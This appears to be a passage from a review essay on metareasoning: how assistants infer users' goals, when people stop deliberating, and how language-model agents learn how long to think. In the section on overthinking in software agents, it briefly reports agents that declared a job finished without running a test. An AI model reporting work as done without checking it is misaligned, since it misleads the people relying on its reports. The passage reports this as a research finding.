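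Javdani and colleagues avoid this by updating only on the user's commands, judging each one from the arm's position at the time. The arm's four movements then leave the belief at 0.667. Some feedback can still remain, because their model shifts the belief towards an object when the arm stays close to it, and the robot may have done much of the moving. They also assume that the goal never changes and that people steer as if the robot were not helping.

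Aronson and Short (2024), in *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance*, found that people change how they steer when a computer assists them. In their first study, 24 people used arrow keys to move a fast ball and pop bubbles. In one version the players had full control, and in another the computer supplied half of each movement. In a third, the computer did all the moving, and the keys affected only its estimate of which bubble the player wanted. Ten players described giving only a general direction in the half-assisted version, compared with three under full control. In the third version, ten reported pressing keys more or less at random, so the computer was inferring their goals from presses that carried very little information about them. The recorded key presses also differed significantly between the versions.

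In the second study, 30 people used a robot arm to pick up a cup of sweets while its "assistance" pulled the arm towards points where there was no cup. They succeeded in 35% of their first four attempts, and everyone succeeded at least once in eight attempts. Some found positions where the arm would hover steadily above a cup, and others first moved it around to learn how it responded. The tasks were simple, and without an unassisted version for comparison, the study does not show how much the false assistance hindered people. But it does show that a command may be a response to the robot instead of a sign of the goal. If the arm drifts towards the coffee and the user pushes the other way to hold it still, an assistant that ignores its own pull will treat the push as evidence that the user wants tea.

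### Restricted controls and eye gaze

Controls can also hide the goal. Aronson and Admoni's *Gaze Complements Control Input for Goal Prediction During Assisted Teleoperation* first shows why joystick commands are often good evidence. Under the Boltzmann model, the more a wrong movement would lose, the less likely the user is to make it. Suppose the robot copies the user, who has two possible movements, each right for one of two equally likely goals. If β is 1 and a wrong movement loses R, the expected loss is R/(1 + e^R), which is 0.27 when R is 1 but only 0.03 when R is 5.

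The result depends on the user being able to make the best movement. Many robot arms have a joystick that controls only two directions at a time, so the user has to switch modes to control the others. In Aronson and Admoni's task, the arm started midway between two cups. People usually moved it forward and tilted the gripper first, which they had to do for either cup. Meanwhile, the robot could also have moved sideways and turned the gripper to suit the right cup, but it could not infer from the commands which cup that was.

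A person's gaze can reveal the goal earlier. Twelve people controlled the arm from home, watching it on a screen while an eye tracker followed their gaze. The system assumed that gaze and joystick input were independent given the goal, so it multiplied their probabilities. In 21 of the 47 trials that used both, gaze gave a prediction within the first 20 seconds. Those trials were shorter and took less steering than trials with the joystick alone. This comparison may overstate the benefit of gaze, since people may look at their target early when a trial is already going well. Across all 47 trials, adding gaze brought no significant improvement.

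Predicting the goal from gaze alone worked badly, partly because people never looked directly at either cup in 35% of trials. A mistaken prediction could also reinforce itself. If someone glanced at the wrong cup, the arm moved towards it, and they looked at that cup again to avoid a collision. The system counted the second look as further evidence that they wanted that cup. One participant compared the experience to holding "a slimy eel", and some gave up and changed their goal to fit what the robot was doing. Updating on the user's signals alone does not prevent this, because the robot's own movement caused the second look.

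### Changing goals

A user may also change their mind. After 30 steps, a tea drinker has taken an average of ten more tea steps than coffee steps. If they then decide on coffee, they need a net eleven coffee steps to put coffee ahead, which takes 33 steps on average. If the assistant's belief is capped at 0.95, as in Fu and colleagues' work, five net steps are enough, which takes 15 on average. But with the cap, the assistant can never make tea without asking when unwanted tea carries a loss of 50, because it would have to be 98% sure.

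A goal that is fixed today may differ tomorrow. *Vision* (An, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes not knowing a person's preference from knowing that it varies. An assistant might put the probability that a user will choose tea at 0.5 because it has never met the user, or because it has seen the same user choose tea on 50 of 100 mornings. If it started out treating every long-run frequency of tea as equally likely, seeing the user choose tea the next morning raises its estimate to 0.667 for the new user, but only to 0.505 for the familiar one.

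Asking the new user about their usual preference may be worthwhile, because the answer will help on many later mornings. That question is useless for the familiar user, but asking what they want today may still be worth up to 7.5. If the choice varies because the user likes both drinks equally, asking about today is useless too, because either drink is worth 10. An and colleagues suggest that when a preference keeps varying despite long observation, an assistant should stop trying to predict it. It could rotate among acceptable options or choose the most reversible one, and ask only when the consequences are substantial. Their paper proposes these ideas as a research direction and does not test them.

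### Habits as a starting point

A user's habits can provide evidence before the first step. Someone who drinks coffee on 80% of mornings starts the day with odds of 4 to 1 on coffee, the same as after a lead of two. Serving coffee immediately is worth 7, compared with 5.2 if the assistant starts from even odds and has to wait. But on the other 20% of mornings, the assistant serves the wrong drink before watching any steps.

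In *Robots That Take Initiative*, Patel and Chernova (2026) use habits this way for a household robot. Their program, GAP, has a language model sort past activity into goals, such as making a cereal breakfast. It then learns how the user usually pursues each goal and trains a network to predict which goal will come next and when. A particle filter tracks the goals already under way.

The experiments compared GAP in three simulated households with two earlier methods, SLaTe-PRO and STREAK, which predict the user's next actions directly from routines. One simulated user followed a script and adjusted only when the robot had already moved something. The other used a language model to decide whether to accept, undo or redirect what the robot had done. The table gives the user actions saved, minus the extra actions needed to undo the robot's mistakes.

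| Assistant | Scripted user | User who responds to the robot |
|---|---|---|
| SLaTe-PRO | 16.6% | 2.1% |
| STREAK | 20.3% | -159.9% |
| Language model alone | 19.5% | -174.5% |
| GAP | 30.8% | 17.7% |
| Robot that knows the user's next actions | 51.3% | 44.4% |

Both earlier methods had scored well on fixed recordings, where the robot's actions could not change what the user did next. Once their actions affected the household, their errors accumulated, because each misplaced object created a situation unlike those in the recordings. GAP learned from whether the user kept or undid its changes and avoided repeating a placement the user had just rejected.

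Predicting a goal before the user started on it was harder than recognising one already under way. With the responsive user, 53% of GAP's actions for future goals were useful, compared with 62% for current ones. With the scripted user, the figures were 64% and 80%. Neither simulated user could take up new goals in the time the robot saved. Patel and Chernova say studies with real people are still needed.

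## How do people decide when to stop thinking and act?

People often have to act before they have finished thinking. Gershman, Horvitz and Tenenbaum (2015), in *Computational rationality*, describe a driver on the way to an important talk who sees a traffic jam ahead. The driver has a few seconds to decide whether to take the last exit for several miles. Imagining each route in detail would lead to a better choice, but the driver would miss the exit while doing it. The driver also has to decide how much to think, how far ahead to plan, and whether to stop rehearsing the talk.

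People deciding when to stop thinking and act face the same problem as the assistant in the kitchen. Psychologists have borrowed the theory of metareasoning to explain how people solve it. Most of their evidence is about choices people make for themselves.

### The best use of a limited mind

Since the 1970s, experiments have found many ways in which people break the rules of probability and expected utility. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, argue that these rules are too strict a standard for a mind with limited time. They compare people instead with the best way of thinking that a human brain could carry out, which is the one with the highest value of

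expected utility of the result - expected cost of the thinking

Thinking takes time, effort and attention that the person could have used for something else. To apply the method, a researcher describes the problem, lists the mental operations a person might use and what each one requires, and works out which procedure gives the best trade-off. The researcher then compares the procedure's predictions with what people do, and revises the assumptions if the two don't match.

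Lieder and Griffiths describe someone choosing among seven gambles who wants to win at least $5. If the second gamble always pays more than that, the person may take it without looking at the other five. This simple rule, taking the first option that is good enough, is called satisficing. It ignores most of the available information, but it can be the best rule when inspecting each option takes time or effort.

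Limited thinking may also explain some mistakes. Gershman and colleagues suggest that people often consider only a few hypotheses, like a particle filter with few guesses. Someone who reads "The old man the boats" may keep reading "man" as a noun even after the rest of the sentence rules that out. The particle filter that has lost all its coffee guesses makes the same kind of error.

People also have to decide when to stop searching their memories. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (Oh and Gobet, 2025) describes a model in which people base this decision on whether they feel they know the answer. For example, a host trying to remember how a guest takes tea keeps trying if the answer feels close, and otherwise gives up and can ask.

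### Quick choices and the decision bound

Psychologists have studied the trade-off between speed and accuracy most thoroughly in simple perceptual choices. In a typical experiment, a person watches dots on a screen and reports whether more of them are moving left or right. According to the drift-diffusion model, the person keeps a running total of the evidence for one answer minus the evidence for the other, and responds when the total reaches an upper or lower bound. This rule is the continuous version of waiting for one drink to lead by a certain number of steps, and is closely related to Wald's test.

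A higher bound makes choices slower but more accurate, as a larger lead does in the kitchen. The best bound depends on how valuable the time is. In many experiments, people make one choice after another and try to earn as much as possible per second. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one earns nothing, and the evidence arrives as in the drinks example. The table shows the points earned per 100 steps for a short and a long pause between choices.

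| Lead required | Right answers | Pause of 10 steps | Pause of 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 67% | 6.1 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 80% | 5.9 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 89% | 5.2 | 3.3 |

With the short pause, the best strategy is to answer as soon as either side leads. With the long pause, a few more steps of evidence add little to the total time, so waiting for a lead of two is worthwhile.

People seem to set the bound too high by this standard. Lieder and Griffiths cite research on perceptual choices in which people gathered more evidence than they needed to maximize their earnings. This may not hold for longer decisions, where the evidence and stakes are less clear.

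### Does the bound fall over time?

The drinks example calls for a constant bound because the assistant knows how informative each step is, so any number of ties leaves it as uncertain as it was at the start. People often don't know how informative their evidence is. Suppose one user in five moves around the kitchen in a way unrelated to the drink they want. A long series of ties then suggests that the current user is one of them and that more watching won't help.

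If the user is patient, with a c of 0.5, the assistant should start by waiting for a lead of two. If the drinks are still tied after 14 steps, it should serve as soon as either one leads. If they are still tied after 48 steps, it should serve immediately. A deadline can also lower the lead it needs, because any lead is enough when there is no time for another step.

Psychologists disagree about whether people lower their bounds in this way. Some think people need less evidence as time passes, or feel a growing urge to respond. Others think a fixed bound explains most of the data just as well. A falling bound would make slow choices less accurate than quick ones, but so can a fixed bound when some choices are harder than others. A drop in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the bound has fallen. For example, in the kitchen with one unreadable user in five, an assistant that always waits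 for a lead of two is right 74% of the time when the lead comes after two steps, but only 70% of the time when it comes after 16, because more of the users who take that long are unreadable.

### Deciding from one or a few samples

People may also stop early when they already have all the evidence and only need to think about it. *One and Done?* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) models this thinking as sampling. In each sample, a person imagines one way the world might be and notes which action would be right in that case. More probable possibilities come to mind more often. After one or more samples, the person takes the action that was right in most of them.

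Suppose that someone's evidence supports a belief of 0.7 in tea. With one sample, they choose tea 70% of the time and coffee 30% of the time, so their chance of being right is

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

With three samples, the majority favours tea 78.4% of the time, and the chance of being right is

0.784 × 0.7 + 0.216 × 0.3 = 0.61

Exact reasoning always chooses tea and is right 70% of the time. It may take longer, although it sounds better. Suppose the person is serving a long queue and only the right drinks count. Serving each drink takes eight seconds, and imagining each case takes one second.

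| Samples per user | Chance of the right drink | Drinks served in an hour | Right drinks in an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 450 | 225 |
| 1 | 58% | 400 | 232 |
| 3 | 61% | 327 | 201 |
| 5 | 63% | 277 | 176 |

One sample is best. Exact reasoning would do better only if it took less than about 2.9 seconds per user.

If each wrong drink cancels out a right one, however, three or five samples are better than one at a belief of 0.7, with a net score of about 74 or 75 instead of 64. But Vul and colleagues point out that extra samples help most at beliefs around 0.7. Near 0.5, even perfect reasoning is little better than a guess, and near 1, the first sample almost always gives the right answer. When they average over all beliefs, treating each as equally likely, one sample is best even with this penalty, as long as acting takes less than about ten times as long as drawing a sample. Rules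 that stop once one option has enough of a lead use about as few samples on average.

The best number of samples rises slowly with the number of options, roughly as the logarithm of one more than the number of options. Going from three drinks to seven therefore adds about as many samples as going from seven to 15. People's response times follow a similar pattern, known as the Hick–Hyman law.

### Evidence that people sample

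One sign of sampling is that people can be accurate as a group while disagreeing widely as individuals. In a 2006 study by Griffiths and Tenenbaum, people predicted a cake's total baking time after being told it had already been in the oven for, say, 45 minutes. The median predictions were close to those of an ideal reasoner who knew the real distribution of baking times. Mozer, Pashler and Homaei objected that these were averages over many individuals, each of whom might know only a few examples. Vul and colleagues found that the spread of the answers also matched the ideal reasoner's uncertainty. This would happen if each person drew one or a few samples from a good mental model, but it could also happen if each person remembered only a few cakes.

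Repeated guesses help distinguish these explanations. If a person's beliefs are simply biased, two guesses should have the same error no matter how much time separates them. Vul and colleagues cite a study in which a person's guesses became less alike the longer the gap between them, which suggests that people draw new samples once they have forgotten the old ones.

Vul and colleagues also asked whether people use more samples when more is at stake. They reanalysed 25 experiments in which people repeatedly predicted which of two outcomes would occur. If one outcome occurs 70% of the time, people often predict it about 70% of the time, as they would if they drew one sample per prediction. Someone who predicts it 84% of the time behaves as if they kept sampling until one outcome led by two. Across the experiments, the estimated number of samples rose with the amount people could gain by always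 predicting the more likely outcome (r = 0.61, 95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.81). The experiments also differed in other ways, so the correlation does not prove that higher stakes caused people to think more.

Vul and colleagues do not think people decide everything this way. In perception and movement, people often come closer to exact reasoning, and they seem to use many samples when judging how probable something is. The researchers' calculation also treats each sample as an independent draw from the correct belief, and drawing such a sample may itself take a lot of thought.

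People who consider only a few samples will often miss a rare disaster. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a user cannot drink milk and that adding it would then lose 20. Someone who imagines one case misses this possibility 95% of the time, and someone who imagines three misses it 86% of the time. Vul and colleagues suggest that people might imagine high-stakes cases more often than their probability warrants. If leaving out milk that the user wants loses 2, and the person samples each case in proportion to its probability times its stakes, they imagine the dangerous case 34% of the time. They then have to correct for this, or they will be too cautious. *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making* similarly proposes that people's tendency to dwell on extreme events may be a rational use of limited time.

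### Recording how people plan

It is hard to tell when people stop thinking, so one online game recorded each step of planning as a click. Its 95 players moved a cartoon spider through a web with 16 hidden rewards, each worth -10, -5, 5 or 10 points. Every route took three moves. Before moving, players could click on a reward to reveal it, as long as it was next to the start or to a reward they had already revealed. A three-second delay followed each click, so planning more meant waiting longer. Players could stop clicking and move at any time.

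The researchers calculated the best planning strategy for different costs of a click and compared it with what people did over 25 rounds. Players earned 0.92 points less per round than they could have with the same number of clicks, but 4.94 points more than if they had clicked at random. 81.5% of their clicks explored a route that looked at least as good as any other, compared with 51.7% of random clicks.

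Much like the best strategy, players were also more likely to stop when they had found a good route, especially when it was well ahead of the next best. This gap matters because one more reward could reverse the order of two routes worth 15 and 10 points so far, but not of two worth 15 and -10. However, players responded too weakly to the gap. Its weight in a statistical model of their stopping decisions was 1.68, compared with 4.64 for the best strategy.

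In a second experiment, with 298 people, the researchers varied where the large rewards and penalties could appear. When these came at the start of each route, people tended to check the start of several routes. When they came at the end, people tended to follow one route to its end before trying another. A myopic rule did poorly both at earning points and at predicting people's clicks. It assigns little value to revealing a small reward at the start of a route, even if this is the only way to reach a large one at the end.

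A third experiment, with 291 people, let players click anywhere. When the large rewards were at the end, players usually looked there first. But when rewards of every size could be anywhere, they worked forward from the start. For 92.4% of their clicks, they had already revealed the previous spot on the route, compared with 75.5% for the best strategy. This habit hurt their results only slightly, and it may reflect how people normally imagine plans.

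These results show that people can learn to stop planning at a sensible point when they have clear rewards, practice and immediate feedback. They may do worse in ordinary life. The game displayed everything players had learned, so they didn't have to remember it, and each move had a predictable effect. Clicking may also have changed how they planned.

### Can the theory explain anything?

Critics object that a researcher can make almost any behaviour look rational by choosing suitable costs. In the drinks example, the researcher can assign a c of 1 to a person who serves after one step and a c of 0.3 to one who waits for a lead of three. If the researcher infers c only from the behaviour it is meant to explain, the explanation is circular.

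Lieder and Griffiths accept that this is a danger. They say researchers should measure mental limits independently where they can, and otherwise test whether costs estimated from one task predict behaviour in another. For example, if a person's c is 0.3 and both payoffs double, to 20 and -10, the theory predicts that they will wait for a lead of four. If they still serve at a lead of three, the estimate of c or the theory is wrong. They admit that mental costs remain hard to measure, which is why many explanations of this kind have not yet passed such a test.

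Colombo (2020), in *Resource-rationality as a normative standard of human rationality*, accepts resource-rational analysis as a method for studying the mind but not as a standard for how people ought to think. This matters to an assistant's designer because, even if a model predicts that users will act on one sample, that doesn't mean they should. Lieder and Griffiths (2020) call resource-rational analysis a methodological advance in their reply to this and other commentaries. In their original article, they say it is too early to know how closely people match it.

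A further objection is that finding the best way to use thinking time is too hard for a human mind. Lieder and Griffiths reply that people don't have to solve this problem each time they decide. Evolution and experience may already have given them simple rules that work well, just as a designer can give an assistant a stored table. Lieder and Griffiths don't expect these rules to be perfect, especially in unfamiliar situations or where mistakes have few consequences.

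Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017) give some support to this reply in *Learning to select computations*. They note that the chess computer Deep Blue examined 200 million positions per second to beat Garry Kasparov, who played at almost the same level while examining about three per second. They suggest that people learn from experience which thoughts are worth having. Their program learned when to stop by combining the value of one more observation, the value of perfect information and the penalty for continuing. In a simple prediction task, it never scored more than 5.2% below the best rule, and on average it scored 20.3% above a myopic rule.

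The program shows that a few simple quantities can be enough to guide the decision to stop, but not that people learn the same way. It tested 500 versions of its rule on 2,500 practice problems each, or 1.25 million in total, which is far more practice than a person gets.

### Stopping on someone else's behalf

Unlike the players in the spider game, people who help others have to work out someone else's goal, and much of the harm from delay or error falls on that person. The people in *Act or Clarify?*, who weighed their uncertainty against what they stood to lose, were closer to this situation.

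In Wang and colleagues' recordings, people supervising a robot also had to judge from part of a movement, and many corrected it late. They already knew where the robot should go and were judging where it was going. Their delays therefore show how long people wait before stepping in, not how long they need to infer an unknown goal.

A helper may also wait too long because the delay doesn't bother them. A relaxed helper who behaves as if c were 0.3 will wait for a lead of three. For a hurried user, whose c is 1, waiting that long is worth only 1.33, while serving after the first step is worth 4.

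A helper who decides from one sample has the opposite problem. After one tea step, the helper's belief that the user wants tea is 0.667, and serving tea has an expected value of 5. A helper who imagines one possible goal and acts on it serves tea only two thirds of the time. The user then gets the right drink 56% of the time, and the expected value falls to 3.33. Two more samples would raise it to 3.7, so they are worth taking only if the delay from each one reduces that value by less than about 0.19.

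The assistant infers the goal from the user's steps, so how many samples the user draws before each step also affects how much that step reveals. If users choose each step from a single sample, and that sample points to a suitable step two thirds of the time, each step favors the goal it suits by 2 to 1, as in the drinks example. If they draw three samples when the choice matters more, they take a suitable step 74% of the time, and the odds rise to almost 3 to 1. An assistant that still assumes 2 to 1 will wait too long when the user is choosing carefully.

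## Can a language-model assistant learn how long to think?

A stopping rule worked out in advance is only as good as its designer's assumptions about the user and the task. An assistant can instead learn a rule by testing many versions on practice problems and keeping the one that gets the highest reward.

### Learning a mix of two estimates

Callaway and colleagues' program estimates the value of further computation from two quantities: the value of computing just one more step before acting, which is usually too low, and the value of perfect information, which is too high. It takes a weighted average of the two, subtracts a scaled penalty for computing, and tunes the weights by trying different values.

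In the drinks example, a weight of 7/8 on the one-step value and 1/8 on perfect information works well:

| Lead | One-step value | Value of perfect information | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 3.13 |
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 0.38 |

The assistant watches as long as the average is above c. It therefore waits for a lead of two with the patient user, whose c is 0.5, and serves the hurried user, whose c is 1, after one step. Each rule is the best one for that user.

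The right weights depend on the penalty for thinking. In a simple prediction task, where a right answer scored 1 and a wrong one scored -1, the researchers fitted weights to the exact value of computation. The weight on perfect information was 0.76 when the penalty for each observation was 0.001, and zero when it was 0.1. At the higher penalty, there is little point in planning beyond the next observation.

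Callaway and colleagues also tested choices among two to five options. Their program reached 99.1% of the best possible score, while a neural network trained with a standard reinforcement learning method reached about 88%, despite at least five times as much practice. In a hypothetical emergency, the program had 24 hours of supercomputer time to simulate a tornado's effect on up to 30 cities before a manager decided which to evacuate. It took a few milliseconds to choose each simulation and at least 15 minutes to run it, so the time spent choosing hardly mattered. The program's choices led to better evacuation decisions than spreading the simulations evenly over the cities.

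### Charging a language model for its tokens

A language model thinks by writing reasoning tokens before it answers, and each token takes time and money. De Sabbata, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, turned the value of computation into a reward for training such models:

reward = log P(answer | question, reasoning) - log P(answer | question) - γ × log(number of tokens)

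The first two terms measure how much the reasoning raises the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. The last term is a penalty weighted by γ.

Suppose γ is 0.1 and the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 without reasoning. If 100 tokens of reasoning raise this to 0.9, the reward is 0.59 - 0.46 = 0.13. If 20 tokens raise it to 0.85, the reward is 0.53 - 0.30 = 0.23, so the shorter reasoning is better. If the model starts at 0.95 and 20 tokens raise this to 0.99, the reward is 0.04 - 0.30 = -0.26, so the model should have answered almost at once.

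During training, the model writes four chains of reasoning for each question. If none of them leads to the correct answer, it tries again with the answer as a hint. The researchers rank the successful chains by reward and train the model on the best one for each question. They repeat this with more questions each time.

De Sabbata and colleagues trained three small models on science, common-sense, mathematics and logic questions. They compared the method with STaR, an earlier method that trains a model on its own successful reasoning, however long that reasoning is.

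| Model | Accuracy, STaR | Accuracy, token cost | Tokens, STaR | Tokens, token cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 63.2% | 64.7% | 157 | 123 |
| Llama-3-8B | 63.9% | 64.4% | 120 | 96 |
| Mistral-7B | 60.1% | 60.5% | 157 | 114 |

The new training shortened Mistral-7B's responses more on easy questions, defined as those Phi-2 could answer without reasoning, than on hard ones. Mistral-7B wrote 32 tokens on easy questions, compared with 98 after STaR, and 125 on hard questions, compared with 149 after STaR. On a broad test of subjects outside the training set, the three models used 29% to 55% fewer tokens than with STaR, at about the same accuracy. All three models are now old, and today's reasoning models write far longer chains of reasoning.

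Because the penalty is logarithmic, going from 1,000 tokens of reasoning to 2,000 adds no more to it than going from 10 to 20. De Sabbata and colleagues chose a logarithm because a constant penalty per token made training less stable and gave worse results. But a user waiting for a drink loses c for every step, however many came before. Training with a single γ also teaches the model one habit for all users, although hurried and patient users need different amounts of thinking.

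### Choosing a budget for each problem

Later methods let the model decide early how much to think. In *Learning When to Think* (Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet, 2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters uses the first token of its response to choose among no reasoning, brief reasoning and long reasoning. After training, its accuracy on held-out mathematics problems stayed close to the original model's. Its brief answers were right more often than its long ones, which suggests it kept long reasoning for harder problems. *Efficiently Learning To Reason or Not to Reason* (2026) trains only the token that begins a stretch of reasoning.

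A model can sometimes be trained to reason more briefly without losing accuracy. *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (2026) compares several training methods on a small DeepSeek model. One of them, AdaptThink, cut the average response on the Minerva mathematics problems from about 6,200 tokens to 2,900, while accuracy rose from 30.1% to 32.3%. On another problem set, it nearly halved the length but lowered accuracy from 83.2% to 80.4%.

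A model can also stop partway through its reasoning. *Adaptive Stopping of Streamed Reasoning for Language Model Agents* (2026) presents *StreamStop*, a method for agents that uses a separate program to read the reasoning as it appears. The program learns from past runs how much reasoning the model needs before its next action matches the one it would choose after reasoning in full. The method tests for convergence, so it can save tokens that would not change the action, but it does not assess whether a small improvement is worth the delay.

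*Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) lets the user set an acceptable error rate instead of a number of tokens. The system stops when the model is confident enough to answer, and also when the problem looks unsolvable. Without the second rule, a model that never became confident would use all its allowed tokens on the problems where thinking helps least.

### Overthinking in software agents

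An agent that can act must also choose between reasoning about something and trying it, which is often the faster way to find out. In *The Danger of Overthinking*, Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025) studied this choice with 19 models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults to repair. They define overthinking as relying on internal reasoning instead of seeking feedback from the environment. Some agents kept planning and hardly acted. Others issued a series of commands, each depending on the one before, without waiting to see whether the first had worked, or declared the job finished without running a test.

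A language model rated about 4,000 runs for overthinking on a scale from 0 to 10, without information about whether the repair had succeeded. Models with higher average overthinking scores repaired fewer faults. Smaller models also tended to get higher scores, so weaker general ability may explain part of the pattern.

A model can use more tokens without overthinking more in this sense. OpenAI's o1 had an overthinking score of 2.77 at low reasoning effort and 2.43 at high effort. High effort also repaired more faults, 29.1% compared with 21.0%, but cost $1,400 instead of $400. Running the low-effort version twice and keeping the attempt with the lower overthinking score repaired 27.3% for $800. When the researchers let the high-effort model call its tools through a built-in format, it repaired 47.7% of faults and its overthinking score fell to 1.05. Newer models repair far more faults, but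 the experiment still shows that changing how an agent acts can improve its repair rate more than changing how long it thinks.

*CLASHarness* (2026) finds a similar complication in newer agents that operate computers. Across ten models, those that wrote more reasoning tokens passed fewer tests (ρ = -0.70). Yet when the researchers raised each model's effort setting from low to high, five improved, four did not change and one got worse. That one, Gemini 3.5 Flash, fell from 13.5% to 3.0% because it repeated the same reasoning until it ran out of its 20 steps. The comparison between models is therefore weak evidence of how more thinking would affect any one of them.

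Extra effort can also change what an agent thinks about. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) reports that agents at higher effort settings can devote a smaller share of their reasoning to drawing conclusions from what they already have, and more to retrieving information, interpreting results and checking their work. The balance varies greatly with the task. So more computation can lead an agent to gather more evidence, at least from the environment.

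### When the world keeps moving

Most agents learn on tasks that pause while the agent thinks. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents three games that move on after a fixed number of tokens, whether or not the agent has chosen an action. The agent has to cross a busy road, steer a snake towards food that disappears, or cook with a partner.

An agent that planned at length with DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.92 out of 1 with 32,000 tokens per move, but 0.05 with 4,000. One that always answered quickly with DeepSeek-V3 kept up with the game, but its score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games became harder. The researchers' own system, AgileThinker, runs a slow planner and a fast actor side by side. The actor reads whatever the planner has written so far, so it can use unfinished reasoning, as in an anytime algorithm. AgileThinker's score fell only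 to 0.58 under the tightest time limit and to 0.50 in the hardest games. These models needed about six minutes to write 8,000 tokens, so the test conditions were far from those an assistant would face in a kitchen.

AgileThinker still needs a designer to decide how many of each move's tokens the fast model gets. The best allowance was about 5,000 of 8,000 tokens in the road game and about 2,000 in the other two. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (Schneider, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) trained a single small model, Qwen3-4B, to decide for itself how long to think. Unlike in ordinary training, the game kept moving during practice, new observations reached the model in the middle of its reasoning, and the time allowed per move shrank gradually from 1,600 tokens to the target.

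The table compares the new method with ordinary training and with training under a fixed token limit for each move. It shows how the model did on a version of the road game it had not trained on, in which it had to cross the road and come back.

| Training | Tokens per move | Hit while still thinking | Made a fatal move | Won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game waits | 400 | 50.8% | 0% | 49.2% |
| Game waits | 50 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
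| Fixed token limit | 400 | 0% | 2.8% | 97.2% |
| Fixed token limit | 50 | 0% | 75.8% | 24.2% |
| Real-time training | 400 | 3.4% | 2.0% | 94.6% |
| Real-time training | 50 | 19.0% | 11.7% | 69.3% |

The model trained in a game that waited for it to think reasoned perfectly but died because it thought for too long. A fixed limit on thinking removed that danger but forced the model to move before it knew where the cars were. Real-time training taught the model to accept some of both risks, as a good stopping rule should. A version of AgileThinker built from the same small model did much worse, averaging 18% of the available reward on unpractised tasks.

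Increasing the pace gradually during training helped most when the model had little time to think. On the snake tasks used for training, with 50 tokens per move, the model earned a reward of 0.85 when the pace increased in stages and 0.60 when it trained at full speed from the start. The method is hard to use outside a simulator because a trainer can't slow down the physical world. Schneider and colleagues also tested only one small model and two simple games.

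### Acting while a slower process checks

An agent can also use its thinking time to start on the action it will probably choose. In *Speculative Actions* (Ye, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025), a fast model guesses the next step and begins the work that would follow, while a slower model or a person decides on the actual step. If the guess matches, part of the work is already done; otherwise the system discards the early work.

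A chess test of this used GPT-5 at high effort as the player and at low effort as the guesser. With three guesses per move, at least one was right 54.7% of the time, and the game took 19.5% less time. If a guesser needs no time and is right with probability p, looking one step ahead saves at most p/(1 + p) of the time a long task takes. This limit is a third when p is 0.5, and it is never more than half.

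Speculation can also start before the user finishes a message. In a simulated shop, the system guessed what a customer would ask next and looked up the records in advance. It correctly guessed between 22% and 38% of the lookups it needed. At its fastest, guessing took two or three seconds, while a customer takes about 30 seconds to type a message. Guessing ahead is useful only if a wrong guess does little harm, so Ye and colleagues restrict it to steps that the system can undo. Each extra guess also uses tokens, so their rule adds one only while the time it is expected to save is worth more than those tokens.

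Later systems learn to guess better. *Speculate with Memory* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives the guesser a record of past tasks, including its own mistakes, and lets it start only actions that read information without changing anything. The share of correct predictions rose from 16.3% to 40.0% in a simulated household and from 12.7% to 19.9% in customer service.

*LEAP* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a guesser with 0.6 billion parameters on the past actions of the much larger agent it was to predict. Training raised its agreement with one agent, Qwen3-32B, from 2–25% to 64–75%, depending on the benchmark. Whole tasks ran 1.10 to 1.63 times as fast, with no consistent change in success. A more accurate guesser did not always save more time. On two planning benchmarks, Qwen3-32B with its reasoning switched off predicted the decisions it made with reasoning on at least as well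 as the small model did, but each guess took more than three times as long. Tasks ran only 1.16 and 1.13 times as fast with it, compared with 1.50 and 1.38 times with the small model.

*DualSpec* (2026) suggests which steps to leave to the fast model when an agent researches a topic online. Opening a page and extracting facts from it need little deliberation. Writing a search query needs more, because the agent has to turn a vague research goal into precise terms.

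This checking does not catch misunderstandings of the user's goal, because the slow model only compares the guess with its own choice. If both models choose coffee for a user who wants tea, speculation makes the assistant bring the wrong drink sooner.

### Solving the task and understanding the request

An assistant's thinking budget covers both planning how to carry out the task as it understands it and working out what the user meant. Suppose careful planning would raise the value of the right drink from 8 to 10, while the wrong drink is still worth -5. If the assistant believes its chosen drink has a 0.5 probability of being right, serving it without planning has an expected value of 1.5, and planning first raises this to 2.5. Asking the user and then serving without planning is worth 7, after a penalty of 1 for the question. Once the assistant knows the answer, planning adds 2 instead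 of 1, because the assistant no longer risks planning the wrong drink.

A higher effort setting does not determine how the model divides its tokens between the two. In the REVOIR experiments, for example, more reasoning effort did not lead ReAct to ask more questions. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) finds that research agents often fail to act on an ambiguity they have noticed, and usually state an assumption and carry on instead of asking. In three of the four conditions tested, answer quality fell further in these runs than in runs where the agent mentioned no ambiguity. The stated assumptions may not have caused the larger drop, since agents may notice an ambiguity only when it is severe.

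A designer can direct some of the model's thinking towards working out what the request means. For example, the prompt in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) tells the model to write out up to five interpretations before answering each one. This approach suits questions with short answers better than tasks where the agent has to choose one action.

### Can fully stated tasks teach a model to ask?

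A clarifying question has no value under De Sabbata and colleagues' reward if the task already states everything, because it adds tokens without making a correct answer more likely. A model trained only on such tasks would learn never to ask. Adding ambiguous tasks would not help if nobody answered the model's questions and each task had one approved answer, because the model would then earn the most reward by guessing the most common meaning.

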